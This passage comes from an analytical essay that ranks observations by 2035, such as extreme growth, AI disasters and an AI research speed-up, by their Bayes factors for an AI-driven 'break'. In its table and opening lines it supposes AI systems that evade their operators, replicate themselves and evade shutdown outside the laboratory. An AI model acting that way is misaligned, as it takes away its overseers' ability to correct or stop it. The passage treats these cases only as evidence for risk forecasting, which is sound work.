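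For the same reason, faster research, higher benchmark scores and rising revenue should not count as three separate signs of a break if better models caused all three. A finding that AI had evaded its operators would add more evidence, because a model can improve without doing so.

### Ranking the candidates

The next table applies the procedure to four kinds of evidence. A break here means that AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future by 2100, and each observation counts only if it occurs by the end of 2035. The probabilities are rough judgements, which readers can replace with their own. The last column gives the value of information about the break, as a share of the maximum, for someone with a break prior of 20%.

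| Observation by the end of 2035 | Chance under continuity | Chance under a break | Bayes factor if it happens | Bayes factor if not | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 0.2% | 10% | 50 | 0.90 | 5.5% |
| AI causes two mass-casualty disasters, the second larger | 0.5% | 5% | 10 | 0.95 | 1.8% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | 15% | 60% | 4 | 0.47 | 16% |
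| AI labour at least doubles the pace of AI research at several companies for three years | 30% | 75% | 2.5 | 0.36 | 14% |

Extreme growth comes first because almost nothing in the economic record allows for it. But most breaks would not produce it by 2035, so its absence would mean little. The evaluators' finding has a much smaller factor but is worth about three times as much in expectation, because either answer would be informative. Anyone planning research or monitoring should probably concentrate on the last two rows. The research speed-up has a low factor because METR already reports something similar at Anthropic, and a temporary speed-up would fit continuity fairly well.

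The "if not" column of the second row shows the effect of years without disaster. Nine more such years would multiply the odds of a break by about 0.95, or by a factor closer to 1 if the danger has not yet begun.

The order of these observations changes if the question is the probability of catastrophe. Extreme growth would barely change the forecasts of the concerned group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, but their median would fall from 25% to 2%, a likelihood ratio of 0.06, if most people who had studied the alignment problem carefully agreed on a solution in principle. The sceptics' median would not change. A solution to alignment would be weak evidence about whether a break is coming, but it could make the world after one much safer.

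### What each side should concede now

Optimists should agree that a year of 15% growth would end the argument from continuity, which treats AI as one more technology absorbed at the usual pace. They should also accept large proportional increases in their estimates of the danger. By the sceptics' median answers, the evaluators' finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and two escalating disasters would raise it to 1.3%. A tenfold increase is a concession that could change a decision about a precaution, though pessimists may still find the forecasts disappointingly low.

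Pessimists should agree that the absence of these signs counts against their view. If no evaluator has found the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the median forecast among the concerned should fall from 25% to about 23%. Someone with a 50% break prior who accepts the table's last row should lower it to about 26% if AI labour has not produced a lasting speed-up by 2035. By the same row, an optimist at 5% should go up to about 12% if it has. Pessimists who would interpret both rapid growth and stagnation as signs of danger need to decide beforehand which of the two is more likely if they are right.
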